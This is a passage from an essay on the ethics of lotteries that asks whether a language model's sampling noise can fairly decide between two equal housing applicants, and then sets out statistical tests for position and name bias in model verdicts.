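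Henning attacks the idea of surrogate satisfaction itself. In Henning's example, there is one can of food for several hungry people. One procedure gives everybody a can opener before the can is allocated, while another gives an opener only to the person who gets the can. Anyone in the first procedure has good reason to want an opener, because the can would be useless without it. But recommending that procedure because everybody at least gets an opener would still be "a mean joke". Henning argues that, similarly, someone in a lottery should want a good chance in it, but that does not make the chance a benefit that other procedures fail to provide.

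Henning supports this by comparing two ways of deciding whom to rescue. One is a fair lottery. In the other, the rescuer saves whoever's name he wrote on a slip of paper earlier, and you think it equally likely to be yours or the other person's. Your prospects are the same either way, so you seem to have no self-interested reason to pay for the lottery. If you think the slip slightly more likely to carry your name, you should prefer the slip. But if a lottery chance had value beyond the prospect of rescue, that value would outweigh a small enough advantage for the slip, and you ought to choose the lottery even though it is more likely to leave you to die. Henning regards counting this extra value as double counting.

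The objection is damaging if a chance has to benefit the person who holds it. On Piller's reading, however, Broome's principle of fairness concerns equality between claimants and does not require that either of them benefit. An equal chance could therefore matter as a way of treating Ana and Ben alike, even though Ben ends up with nothing. But Broome then needs to explain in some other way why equality in chances matters and equality in can openers does not.

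Sampling noise could satisfy Broome's account if it gave Ben an equal chance of the place itself. Even odds in the model's output would not be enough because, as Henning points out, a 50% chance of heads is a 50% chance of the good only if people treat the result as binding. If an official would have kept running the files until Ana's name came up, Ben had no chance, whatever the model's odds were.

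### Stone: keeping bad reasons out

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone examines the arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives in Jon Elster's work, and traces all three to what he calls a sanitizing effect. On his account, lotteries are useful because they keep every reason, good or bad, out of the decision. When the good reasons balance, excluding them loses nothing useful, and an official who tosses a coin cannot favour Ana for her manners or Ben for growing up in the official's home town.

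Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, uses a similar argument to defend Brighton and Hove's allocation of school places by lottery, which caused a public outcry. When the parties have equal claims, he prefers a lottery to an auction because it excludes unjust influences. The obvious unjust influence in an auction would be the parents' money.

Sampling can fail to sanitize a decision because the model calculates the probabilities from the files. The names, the phrasing and the order of the files all affect those probabilities, even though the random number that selects a token is independent of them. When the official tosses a coin, by contrast, writing "Ana" on one side and "Ben" on the other does not affect how it falls. Suppose the model gives Ana a 62% chance because her social worker writes fluently and its training has linked fluent letters with deserving applicants. A bad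 reason has then shaped the odds, and the draw only makes its effect intermittent.

An operator could reduce the problem by stripping out names and style and randomly deciding which applicant appears as "A". If the model then always chose A, the applicants would still have equal chances, but only because of the random labelling, which would have worked just as well without a model.

Henning's objection to Stone concerns a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair. After the toss, scientists examine the coin and find it was heavily biased against the loser. Nobody could have exploited the bias, so the toss kept bad reasons out as well as any other would have, yet the loser seems to have a complaint. Something like this happened with the American military draft lottery of 1970. Statisticians charged that the draw had not been random, but courts upheld the results as binding in all three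 cases about them.

The gap between sanitizing and equal chances is even wider in another example. A rescuer who doesn't know two people's birthdays rolls a 365-sided die to choose a day of the year, and saves whoever has the next birthday. If one person's birthday falls a week before the other's, the person with the later birthday is saved on only 7 of the 365 days, a chance of about 2%. This method excludes racism and favouritism, but the chances are far from equal. Henning concludes that if excluding bad reasons is all that matters, a lottery is only one of many ways to do it, and simply picking may be another.

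Stone can reply partly by specifying the kind of probability he means. Stone (2010), in *Lotteries and Probability Theory*, compares four conceptions and argues that only the logical one explains what lotteries contribute to decisions. Logical probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. When the rescuer tossed the biased coin, the evidence supported heads and tails equally, so on this conception the chances were equal. That reply keeps the theory consistent, but it will not satisfy a loser who thinks he needed a real chance.

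Stone is stricter than Broome about publicity. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, argues that fair treatment shows only in the allocator's intentions, not in the allocation itself. Ben can see that Ana has the flat, but not whether the official drew lots or preferred her. Stone therefore calls publicity indispensable to fair treatment. Undisclosed noise fails this standard even if its odds are exactly even.

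### Wasserman: an expression of respect

David Wasserman thinks the value of a lottery is expressive. He denies that it gives its losers a share of anything, since nobody can "eat chances". By drawing lots, the council shows Ana and Ben that it takes both claims seriously and ranks neither above the other. He thinks equal epistemic probabilities are enough for this purpose. The council could house Ana if a newly discovered star cluster turned out to have an odd number of stars, and Ben if it had an even number. The number is already fixed, but nobody knows it, so nobody can use it to favour a friend.

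Lazenby tests this view on repeated draws. Suppose Ben lost last month's draw, and the council can now enter either him or a new applicant, Cara, in the next one. If everything else is equal, it seems to be Cara's turn. But on the expressive view, a losing chance gave Ben nothing, so his earlier chance cannot explain why it is Cara's turn. Lazenby's own view can explain it, because he counts an entry in a lottery as a minor sort of satisfaction.

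Sampling noise might meet Wasserman's standard for probabilities. Suppose the official knows that the model leans 80:20 towards one applicant but has no idea which. If both directions seem equally likely, Ben's epistemic probability is half of 80% plus half of 20%, which is 50%. Henning would object to this step because he thinks that someone with strong reason to believe the chances are unequal should not assign them any definite number.

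The larger difficulty is that anyone with access to the model can easily remove this ignorance by running the question fifty times and seeing which way the verdicts lean. The epistemic probabilities are therefore equal only for people who have not checked, and the official may have checked.

Noise does worse as an expression of respect. To show equal respect by drawing lots, the council has to intend to draw lots, and the applicants have to be able to find out that it did. The official didn't intend to, and if Ben read the reply, he would see several paragraphs implying that Ana needs the home more than he does.

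### Sher: the loser who could not have won

In 1980 George Sher raised a puzzle about coin tosses. If the force of the thumb, the spin and the air in the room determine how a coin lands, then only one result was ever possible, and the loser's objective chance of winning was zero. It is then hard to see how equal chances could make the toss fair.

On one reading of Sher's answer, a lottery is fair if the people with the strongest claims would agree to it, whether or not anyone asks them. Their agreement doesn't depend on objective chance. Since none of them can tell whom the coin favours, none has a reason to hold out for a different procedure.

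Consent may be too weak a test of fairness, because people can agree to procedures that have nothing to do with their claims. Ana and Ben might both agree to play chess for the flat, each expecting to win. Their agreement might make the game legitimate between them, but it would not show that skill at chess is a fair way to allocate housing.

We can apply Sher's test to the council by imagining that the official tells Ben everything she knows before she starts. She says that a model will choose, that nobody has measured its odds, that the wording of his file may affect them, and that she could run it again if she disliked the answer. Ben might accept this if the alternative were to let her choose by herself. If she also had a coin, he would have good reason to ask her to flip it instead.

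### Burgers: equal treatment over the whole procedure

In *Choice by chance*, Burgers argues that only certain lottery procedures fully respect people with equal claims, because they are fair and also meet other standards for treating claimants properly. He doubts that a chance at a good can even partly satisfy a claim to it, or that preference, consent or the expression of respect can explain why a lottery is fair. He thinks a view based on equal treatment can keep what is sound in all of these ideas. He agrees with Broome that giving the good to nobody would often be fairer.

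It is hard to say what has to be equal in a fair lottery. An official who sends both files to the same model with the same instructions has treated Ana and Ben alike in one sense, but the model may still name Ana in 80% of its replies. Burgers emphasises that a complex lottery can give participants unequal probabilities without being a weighted lottery. A written reply involves hundreds of separate draws, so it is complex in any ordinary sense, and Ana's odds can be higher without anyone having favoured her.

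Chances can also become unequal over successive draws. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses an example from the philosopher Gerard Vong. Sailors A and B fall overboard, the ship has one buoy, and B wins a fair draw for it. Before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in as well. On Vong's reading of Broome, A has already had his chance, so the crew holds a new draw among B, C and D. Each draw treats its entrants equally, but A and B each had a ½ × ⅓ = 1/6 chance of getting the buoy, while C and D each had a 1/3 chance, with no good reason for the difference.

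Vong would cancel the first draw and give each of the four sailors a 25% chance. Broome objects that B's win would then have no effect. Le Blevennec agrees and favours Broome's suggested solution, in which A stays out of the second draw, B has a 50% chance in it, and C and D have 25% each. Everyone's overall chance is then 25%, because A and B each had a 50% chance of winning the first draw, and the winner has a 50% chance in the second.

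A council faces the same problem if Cara's application arrives after the model has named Ana but before anyone has handed over the keys. Rerunning the model with all three files would cancel Ana's win, even though it may look even-handed. If Le Blevennec is right that winning a fair draw gives the winner a claim to the prize, Ana could object. But she would first have to show that the first run was a fair draw, and the official never meant it as one.

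### Spiekermann: "you could easily have won"

Kai Spiekermann thinks that equal probabilities are only part of what a good lottery provides. The person who allocates the good should also be able to give the loser a reason to accept the result. He compares four ways of choosing between two claimants, Y and Z, whose claims are equal and whose odds are even in every case:

- In Coin Toss, the allocator tosses a fair coin.
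- In Symmetric Conception, the allocator knows that exactly one of them was conceived on an even calendar date, but not which. A test settles it, and that person wins.
- In Asymmetric Conception, Y wins if Y was conceived on an even date, and otherwise Z wins. Z's own date is irrelevant.
- In University Lottery, Y and Z are both 50 and once applied for a degree that Dutch universities allocated by lot. The allocator looks up their old lottery numbers, and the lower one wins.

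After Coin Toss, the allocator can truthfully tell the loser, "you could easily have won", because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have changed the result. The loser of Symmetric Conception can take no comfort from that, because a different date of conception would almost certainly have meant a different sperm and so, Spiekermann assumes, a different person. With a better number, the loser of University Lottery would have been the same person genetically, but he would have studied in another city, made other friends and perhaps married someone else, and by 50 he would have been a rather different man.

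Spiekermann turns these reactions into four desiderata. They refer to a "converse world", a possible world in which people use the same lottery correctly but the winner and loser swap places.

- *Identity Preservation*: whoever loses could have won while remaining the same person.
- *Easy Reversal*: some converse worlds are close to the actual one, so that little would have had to change.
- *Psychological Similarity*: in those close worlds, the person who wins has much the same character, plans and values as the actual loser.
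- *Symmetry*: the design does not make this similarity greater for one claimant than for the other.

Asymmetric Conception does not satisfy Symmetry. If Z loses, he can say that he would have won had a stranger's parents chosen another night, but if Y loses, Y could not have won.

Elster and others hold that the timing of the random event does not matter, since one random event anywhere in the chain makes the outcome random. Spiekermann accepts the mathematics and does not call University Lottery unfair, but he objects that it gives losers a worse reason. It also leaves them with what he calls retroactive disillusion, because they hoped for a win that old records had already ruled out.

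Johann Frick gives the most direct reply. Suppose you hold a ticket in a lottery that an indeterministic device will decide. Someone offers you a little cash to swap it for a scratch card with the same odds, whose result is already fixed. Frick sees no good reason to refuse, and he takes this to show that objective chance has no value of its own.

Spiekermann answers that people can reasonably care about how a result comes about, and that the buyer of a losing scratch card could easily have picked another one. He contrasts this with a vaccine that will save 999,000 children but kill 1,000 who have genes that make it fatal, when there is no time to find out who they are. Every parent faces the same odds, but those 1,000 children could never have survived it. The contrast supports his view of the vaccine better than it supports his reply to Frick. A person choosing a ticket for himself doesn't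 have to justify the result to a loser, so his indifference tells us little about what a council owes Ben.

Sher worried about determinism, but Spiekermann argues that objective chance can exist even in a deterministic world. No human observer can predict a well-thrown coin, even with the best instruments anyone could build, so "you could have won" is true at the level at which people live and decide. But anyone who could have tested the doomed children's genes in time could have predicted which of them would die.

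Suppose Ben asks for a reason, and the official replies that he could easily have won. If the software uses a fresh seed, this is largely true. A different random number a few seconds earlier might have changed one token, and so changed which name the software chose. Ben would still have been the same person with the same plans, as would Ana if she had lost. Sampling can therefore meet all four desiderata, and in this respect it is much more like a coin toss than a conception date.

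But Spiekermann's full reason also includes fair probabilities, and a result could easily have gone the other way even if the probabilities were unfair. By "easily", he means that little would have had to change, not that the change was likely. If the model names Ana in 95 runs out of 100, one different token might still have given Ben the flat, even though his chance was 1 in 20. Given the bias that Gu and colleagues found, the official cannot assume the odds were fair.

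A fixed seed undermines the reason in another way. If the council's standing procedure uses the same seed for everyone, and the computation always gives the same result for the same files, Ben could have won only if one of the files had been different. The difference might be in someone's illness or housing history, which would mean a different life, as in University Lottery. It might also be a typist's stray comma, which Spiekermann's desiderata would allow, but then the chance would come from the typing, and nobody knows the odds of that.

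The hardest assumption to justify is that there was a lottery at all. Henning describes a racist ship's captain who lets someone drown because of the colour of their skin. Days earlier, a colleague had tossed a coin to decide whether to join him on that shift. If the colleague had been on board, the captain would have hidden his racism and acted differently. The coin toss made the opposite outcome equally likely, but it does not make the captain's decision impartial. Henning tentatively suggests that a chance factor makes a lottery only when someone uses it in order to make the decision depend on it.

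Spiekermann's definition of a converse world leads to a similar demand. He does not count a reversal that would have happened by mistake, because an institution cannot defend its procedure by pointing out that it might have gone wrong. So if the council would have regarded a reply naming Ben as an error, the possibility of that reply does not count. If it would have regarded the reply as equally proper, it was willing to let chance decide, and Ben can ask why it used a model to do that.

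| Account | Probability required | Does disclosure matter? | Could sampling noise pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | Equal chances of the good itself, and apparently more than epistemic ones | Not to the fairness of the chance | Yes, if the odds were even and the first verdict was binding |
| Stone | Equal logical probability | Yes, it is indispensable | Not while features of the files can tilt the odds, or while nobody discloses the draw |
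| Wasserman | Equal epistemic probability | Yes, if the draw is to express respect | Only if nobody involved knows which way the model leans and the council means to draw lots |
| Sher | Equal epistemic probability | Nobody has to be asked, but informed claimants would have to agree | Doubtful when a coin is available |
| Burgers | Open to several interpretations, but equal over the whole procedure | Plausibly, as part of treating claimants properly | Only if the whole procedure, including any later run, treats the claimants equally |
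| Spiekermann | Equal objective chance, with a result that could easily have been reversed | The loser must be able to get a true reason on request | Yes, with a fresh seed, even odds and a deliberate decision to let chance settle the case |

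## Whether a lottery is owed at all: picking and natural randomness

These are all accounts of what a good lottery requires, and they matter to Ben only if the council owed him a lottery. If it didn't, the official was free to house either applicant, and could choose by going with whichever name the model produced. A defender who argues this way can no longer conclude that the council treated Ben fairly by giving him a chance, only that it did not wrong him. This weaker conclusion needs no premises about lotteries, only the claim that whoever has to decide may simply pick when the reasons balance.

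### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser introduced the distinction in a 1977 paper, "Picking and Choosing". We choose when taking one of several options is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). We pick when we have no such preference. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical-looking sweets. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take this one rather than that one. People still take a sweet, although Leibniz held that choice is impossible between things that are absolutely indifferent, because a choice needs a reason.

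Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, explains that when reasons leave several options open, a person has to rely on a cause unrelated to reasons, such as one sweet being nearer the hand. Stone distinguishes this from a formal lottery like a coin toss, and concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification.

People also decide in advance how they will pick. In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew mentions a shopper who always takes the left-hand can of soup. The shopper has this habit only because the cans are equally good, so it doesn't show a preference for left-hand cans. Similarly, if a model always named whichever applicant came first in the prompt, that would not show that it rated the first applicant's need more highly.

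Cans of soup have no claims, though. The defence needs it to be permissible to pick between people who do.

### Henning's case against a duty to hold lotteries

Henning challenges what he calls the Lottery Requirement, the principle that someone who can save only one of two people with equal claims must let a fair lottery decide. He argues that none of the existing arguments for it works, and that until one does, we should not blame people who simply pick whom to save. He does not object to lotteries or claim to prove the principle false.

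One of these arguments is Broome's idea of surrogate satisfaction. Besides the can openers, Henning gives the example of losing a coin toss for a place in the lifeboat. The authorities then consider declaring the toss invalid and holding another draw that would give you a lower chance. You would welcome even a small new chance, and it would be bizarre to protest that you were losing the 50% chance you thought you'd had.

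Stone argues that lotteries keep bad reasons out. Henning replies that other methods do so too, including just picking. We pick when we ask one stranger in a crowded street for the time. Something about that stranger may have triggered the pick, but we don't treat it as a reason why we ought to ask that person in particular.

Suppose psychologists discover that in 99 cases out of 100 Henning picks the person with the brightest shirt. The people he could have saved then had very unequal chances. But objecting to this assumes that he owed them equal chances, which is the point in dispute. Henning sees nothing wrong even if he knew about the tendency and did nothing to correct it. Nor does he object if one of the people knew about it and put on a bright shirt, since people in danger are allowed to wave and shout.

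Henning treats race and sex differently. Given the long history of racist and sexist practices, a rescuer who responds to these traits probably does so because of attitudes that are objectionable in themselves, and Henning accepts that such biases must not influence the decision. A supporter of lotteries might reply that we can never be sure what motivates a pick, so everyone should use a coin. Henning answers that a suspicion this broad also undermines the lottery, because somebody must first judge that the claims are equal. A sexist will probably rate a woman's claim lower than a man's from the start, and so never see a tie. If we can't trust people to pick, we can't trust them to judge when a coin is appropriate either, and we would have to draw lots even when one claim looked far stronger.

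The last argument relies on consent. If two people have equal claims to a shared car and agree to toss for it, the loser no longer has an equal claim. But a rescuer can't ask two castaways to agree to a toss, and Henning finds no reason why they would have to agree. Each might accept a toss for fear that the rescuer would otherwise favour the other. But according to the Lottery Requirement, such favouritism would wrong them, so they would be agreeing under duress. The council, unlike the rescuer, can ask Ana and Ben. If both agree to a draw, the result could change their claims as the toss for the car did. That would make a lottery binding between them, but it doesn't show that the council had to offer one.

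Henning admits he feels that a lottery is owed, but he doubts that the feeling goes very deep, because nobody would condemn a lifeboat captain who picked because he had no coin with him. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, since many duties bind people only when they can easily comply. An official whose computer can produce a random number in a second doesn't have the captain's excuse.

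### Did the official pick?

If Henning is right, the official would have done nothing wrong by picking Ana. But the official thought the model's reply was a judgement on the merits, so she didn't think she was picking. Henning's triggers are harmless because the rescuer does not mistake them for reasons. If the council adopts the model's explanation as its grounds, it declares that Ana's claim was stronger, which a picker does not do.

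An official could use a model to pick in the proper sense. She would first have to establish, without using the model, that the claims were balanced. She would then accept the name the model gave and disregard its explanation.

Separating the two steps also weakens Henning's argument about suspicion. His argument rests on a general distrust of human judgement, which applies equally to finding the tie and to breaking it. Distrust of a model can be more specific, because researchers have measured how the order and wording of a prompt affect its answers. If a panel of reviewers has found the claims balanced, evidence that the model favours fluent letters is a reason to distrust its pick, but not the panel's finding. Henning could reply that the official should then go by the next birthday, or anything else free of prejudice. That seems right, so the evidence counts against letting the model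 pick but does not establish a duty to toss a coin.

Henning's argument applies in full when the model both classifies a case as a tie and breaks the tie. A model that undervalues Ben's illness may never classify his case as a tie, and adding a fair draw afterwards would not help him.

### Goods that fall where they lie

Saunders thinks equal claimants should get equal chances, but he allows that nature can sometimes provide them. He uses "natural lottery" to mean leaving goods where they happen to fall, on the assumption that nobody has reason to expect one result more than another. If manna is dropping from the sky and might land anywhere, you and I can agree that it belongs to whoever it lands nearest, without holding a draw. Saunders thinks "first come, first served" often has no better justification than this.

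The arrangement stops being fair if the manna is plainly heading for my land when we discover it, because you could then reasonably reject a rule that favours me. It is also unfair to allocate the good by a personal characteristic. For example, a school might always prefer a white child to an equally qualified black child. The black child can reasonably reject this rule because the actual children already have their skin colour, even though skin colour might look like a lottery to someone who did not yet know which child they would be.

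Saunders applies this to school places. Giving them to the children who live nearest would be fair if families could never move and schools were located at random. But houses near good schools tend to cost more, so the rule predictably favours wealthier parents. He concludes that where a natural lottery may be biased, it is better to draw straws, names or random numbers.

Sampling noise resembles a natural lottery in one respect, since nobody at the council set up a draw and the official accepted whichever name came out. But if the files gave Ana a 62% chance, it is as though the manna fell at random on an island where she owned 62% of the land. If her chance was higher because of her name or her social worker's prose, the result depended on personal characteristics in the way that Saunders rules out.

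A defender can reply that Saunders, like Wasserman, asks only for equal epistemic probabilities, so a bias might not matter if nobody knew which side it favoured. Even then, Saunders would generally prefer a fair coin, if only to remove the suspicion that someone knew. The council would also lose the practical advantage of a natural lottery, since leaving the manna where it fell saves the trouble of holding a draw. Sending two files to a model is more trouble than tossing a coin.

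None of this refutes Henning, because Saunders's preference for an artificial draw assumes that people with equal claims can reject any procedure that gives them less than an equal chance. Henning would question that assumption when the procedure involves no prejudice. Both object to selecting people by skin colour, but they disagree about selecting people because their bright shirts stand out.

### From one pick to thousands

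A rescuer may face such a decision once in a lifetime, so it hardly matters that he would have saved the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100. A deployed model may make those hundred picks and many more. Suppose a housing system handles 1,000 balanced pairs of applicants a year, and in each pair the model picks the applicant with the more fluent supporting letter 62% of the time. Applicants with the more fluent letters then get 620 homes and the others get 380. If fluent letters come mainly from districts where social workers have fewer cases, the model's response to fluency steadily moves housing towards those districts.

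This pattern seems wrong by Henning's own standards for institutions. He says we judge institutions by their long-term effects on how goods are distributed across society, and he accepts that public bodies may have to show that they are impartial. Courts may also have a say, since Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects arbitrariness from non-determinism in machine learning with legal ideas of arbitrariness that bear on due process. The permission to pick is therefore most secure for a private person deciding once, and less secure for the council.

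Even for institutions, Henning doesn't recommend lotteries. He imagines an agency that must repeatedly save either a man or a woman with equal claims. It could toss a coin each time, but men might happen to win most of the tosses for years. Or it could write two alternating lists, one starting with a woman and the other with a man, and toss a coin once to choose between them. Everyone would then have an equal chance, and the totals would be even. But a sexist would gain nothing by choosing one list over the other, so the agency might as well let an official choose. Henning goes further and suggests a quota, with officials free to pick as long as the totals balance.

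The example works partly because he stipulates that people in this society differ in no other way that could cause bias. In a real town, an official who meets a quota for women can still house her friends, provided enough of them are women. A quota for sex also would not correct a bias towards fluent letters; someone would have to notice that bias first. Tossing a coin for each case protects against bias based on any trait, including those nobody has thought to monitor. This gives institutions a good practical reason to use lotteries, even if Henning is right that no individual claimant is owed one.

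Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, also find that scale makes the difference. They discuss software that screens job and loan applicants, not language models. Such software may reject a good applicant because of an accident in its training data, for example because the few people in the data from her college all happened to be poor employees. Creel and Hellman argue that if she calls this arbitrary, she is in effect saying that the employer's tool serves the employer's aims badly. Using such a tool may be foolish, but the employer has no general duty to her to pursue its own interests efficiently.

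They allow exceptions where an employer has promised to use certain criteria or invited people to rely on them, and in criminal justice, where the stakes create duties of accuracy. A council that publishes its criteria may come under the first exception. If Ana and Ben really rank equal, picking between them breaks no promise about the criteria, though it may break a promise that an official will consider each case on its merits.

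A quirk in one employer's software keeps an applicant from one job, but when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, a shared quirk can shut her out of a whole field. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and that the need grows with the number and importance of the opportunities it closes. Exclusion by an arbitrary tool has no such justification, since the tool does not even serve its owner well.

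As a remedy, Creel and Hellman recommend keeping several programs that perform about equally well and selecting one at random for each decision. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified. One program finds all of the ten except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. If every employer uses the first program, Juan is never shortlisted. With random selection between the two, Juan and Alice each get through some of the time.

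Sampling noise might seem to do this already, because a model that gives varying verdicts will not turn down the same person every time. How much it helps depends on the odds. Suppose someone applies for ten homes, each time against one rival with an equal claim, and the same model decides each case with a fresh draw and the same odds:

| Chance of being named each time | Chance of losing all ten |
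|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 0% | 100% |

Noise almost eliminates the problem for people whose odds are even. It does much less for people whose odds are heavily unfavourable, who are the ones Creel and Hellman worry about. Their scheme of switching between programs also changes which arbitrary features count, whereas sampling from a single model leaves the same features skewing the odds in every run. Each program in their scheme must pass a performance test before it joins the pool, but nobody has tested the alternative verdicts that sampling produces. The noise may also change verdicts in cases where the reasons clearly favour one side.

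### What the council could tell Ben

The council can give Ben the reply that goes with the weak conclusion if the reviewers found the claims balanced, the official treated the model's answer as a mere pick, and the council has looked for patterns across its cases and found none that matter. It can then add that, as far as it can tell, nothing objectionable counted against him. It doesn't need to know the odds to say this.

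It cannot say that he had the same chance as Ana. Henning accepts that this is a loss. After a fair lottery, we can tell the loser that we took care to give him an equal chance, but after an arbitrary pick we can say only that we decided for no particular reason, which Henning calls "considerably less consoling".

Under the picking defence, randomness also does not make a decision any better. Henning argues that a permissible pick is arbitrary only as a by-product, because there were no good reasons to separate the claimants and the rescuer did not act on bad ones. Every permissible rescue in his example also saves no more than one person, but nobody thinks rescuers have a duty to save no more than one. On this defence, a model that always named the applicant listed first would do as well as one that varied, provided that the files were not ordered for a bad reason. A defender who thinks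 the variation itself made the decision fairer is making a claim about Ana's and Ben's chances, and has to show what those chances were.

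## How to test whether the sides had equal chances

Running the same prompt many times gives an estimate of how likely a model is to name Ana, but only for that exact prompt. If Ana's file came first, the model may have favoured the first file, whoever it belonged to. A tester therefore also has to change details that should make no difference, such as the order of the files, and count again.

The procedure has six steps:

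1. Fix the input. Save the exact wording, model version and settings of the live system, and turn off anything that might change the input between runs, such as web search or memory of earlier conversations.
2. Send that input many times, starting a new conversation each time, and count how often the model names each applicant.
3. Put Ben's file first and do the same number of runs.
4. Exchange the names, so that Ana's name is on Ben's facts and Ben's is on hers, and repeat.
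5. Reword the files and the instructions without changing the facts, and repeat.
6. Compare the effect of each change with the differences between runs on identical input.

The runs need to be independent. If every run starts from the same seed, 200 matching replies may provide no more evidence than one. Server traffic can also affect the output, so spreading the runs over several days is better than sending them all within a minute.

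The tester should choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of naming Ana on each run. Someone who checks the tally after every run has an 80% chance of seeing a tie at some point, and could stop there and report an even split.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the model names Ana in 14 of 20 runs. A fair coin tossed 20 times can produce 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. Of these, 60,460 contain at least 14 heads and another 60,460 contain at least 14 tails, so a fair coin gives a split of 14 to 6 or wider about 12% of the time. This probability is the two-sided p-value, and by convention researchers count a result as evidence of a lean only if it is below 5%. A split of 15 to 5 would just qualify, at 4.1%.

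So a 14 to 6 split is compatible with both a fair coin and a heavy bias. The 95% confidence interval for Ana's chance runs from about 46% to 88%. If her true chance were 60%, a test of 20 runs would detect the bias only 13% of the time.

The probability that a test detects a lean of a given size is called its power. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs is approximately:

n = ( 1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)) )² / (p − 0.5)²

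Here p is Ana's true chance, 1.96 comes from the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The number of runs rises steeply as the lean gets smaller:

| Ana's true chance | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 20 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 55% | 783 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

A short test can therefore reveal a strong preference but can't confirm that the odds are even. The experiment closest to the council's case, in *Street-Level AI* (2025), had ten runs per set-up. Researchers used records from St. Louis's homelessness services to create ten hypothetical pairs of households, and asked models which household in each pair should get transitional housing. They scored the models from 0, if all ten runs were "vulnerability-oriented", to 100, if all ten were "outcome-oriented". Ten runs are enough to spot a model that always applies the same priority. But ten tosses of a fair coin split 8 to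 2 or more unevenly 11% of the time, so a middling score is weak evidence about the odds.

Even if 194 runs split exactly 97 to 97, the confidence interval for Ana's chance runs from 43% to 57%. An operator who wants to claim equal chances should first state the largest lean it would accept, then do enough runs to rule out anything larger. Narrowing the interval to five points either side of 50% takes about 385 runs.

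### Swapping the order, the labels and the names

Suppose the tester does 97 runs with Ana's file first and 97 with Ben's first. Ana wins 78 runs when her file is first and 19 when it is second. That is 97 of the 194 runs, or half, so a tester who counts wins only by name would find nothing wrong. But counting by position shows that the first file won 156 times.

Ana's chance was about 80% with the applicants listed in one order and 20% in the other, so she didn't have the average chance of 50% in any actual run. If the official lists applicants alphabetically, Ana always has the 80% chance. If the official chooses the order case by case, the official largely chooses who gets the place. Ana has a 50% chance only if something like a coin toss sets the order, and in that case the coin toss makes the process fair.

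Comparing the two orders separates a lean towards a person from a lean towards a position:

| Ana wins when first | Ana wins when second | Average | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No lean |
| 62% | 62% | 62% | A lean towards Ana's file |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | A lean towards the first position |
| 92% | 32% | 62% | Both |

If the model favours Ana's file, swapping the names shows whether it is responding to her name or to the rest of the file. If it still favours Ana after the swap, it is influenced by her name, which should not affect a housing decision. If it still favours the same facts, either the model has a bias or the panel was wrong to find the claims balanced.

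A tester who doesn't balance the order of the options can mistake a model's tendency to pick the first or second one for a moral view. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study of driverless-car dilemmas, in which models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". In that study's scenarios, Case 1 favoured the larger group about three times as often as Case 2 did, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to care about saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg tested 50,000 balanced scenarios, one version of the open model OLMo chose Case 2 in 99% of them.

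Oh and Demberg also exchanged the labels and the scenarios separately. With the small model Mistral-7B, exchanging the labels changed 10% of its choices, while exchanging the scenarios under the labels changed 78%. These figures fit a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that Oh and Demberg propose. A model that followed a label would have changed its choice in both tests, whereas one that followed a position would have changed it only when the scenarios moved.

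Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" also changed many choices, including 20% of those made by Llama 3.1 70B, the largest open model they tested. That model gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.61% of scenarios. These percentages probably overstate the effect of the labels, because the researchers sampled at temperature 0.6 and did not subtract the changes that would come from rerunning the same prompt. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not have the same preferences. Still, under the same prompt changes, the models were much more accurate when one option killed people and the other spared them. Labels and positions seem to matter most when the reasons do not settle the answer, which is when the odds must be even for the defence to work.

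A council can test whether its system leans towards the first or second file without many reruns. If the system puts each pair of files in a random order and records that order, and has no such lean, the first file should win about half the time over many cases, even if some of the cases are clear. Clear cases make a lean harder to detect, though. If only a fifth of the cases are balanced, and the first file wins 80% of those, it wins 56% overall. The council would then need records of about 540 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean.

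### Asking a model to choose at random

A model that recognises a tie may still fail to choose fairly between the sides. Gu and colleagues tested whether models can choose evenly when told to. They asked for one item from a list, with every item equally likely, and repeated the request in separate conversations, 1,024 times in the examples they plot. For the digits 0 to 9, a test of whether the choices were even gave a p-value below 10^-234 for each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The larger and newer models failed as clearly as the others.

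A tiny p-value is strong evidence against even odds, but it does not measure how uneven they are. Another of their experiments shows how uneven the odds can be. They told models to guard four computer servers by inspecting one on each request, and to inspect all four equally often so that an attacker could not predict the choice. If the inspections are even, an attacker who targets the least-inspected server should succeed 75% of the time. The attacker succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which means that the last two models each inspected one of the servers only about once in a thousand requests.

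Reordering the list could also change the preferences. Asked to choose evenly from "left, right, up, down, fire", a model favoured "up". When the list was "up, down, left, right, fire", it tended to choose "left" and "right". Someone who tested only the first order might conclude that the model favours "up" regardless of order.

Changing the settings did not make the odds even. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 2 and several ways of restricting which tokens the software could draw, and the p-values stayed close to zero. At temperatures up to 10, the odds were still uneven, and the models often failed to answer in the required form. The models failed both with and without written reasoning. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

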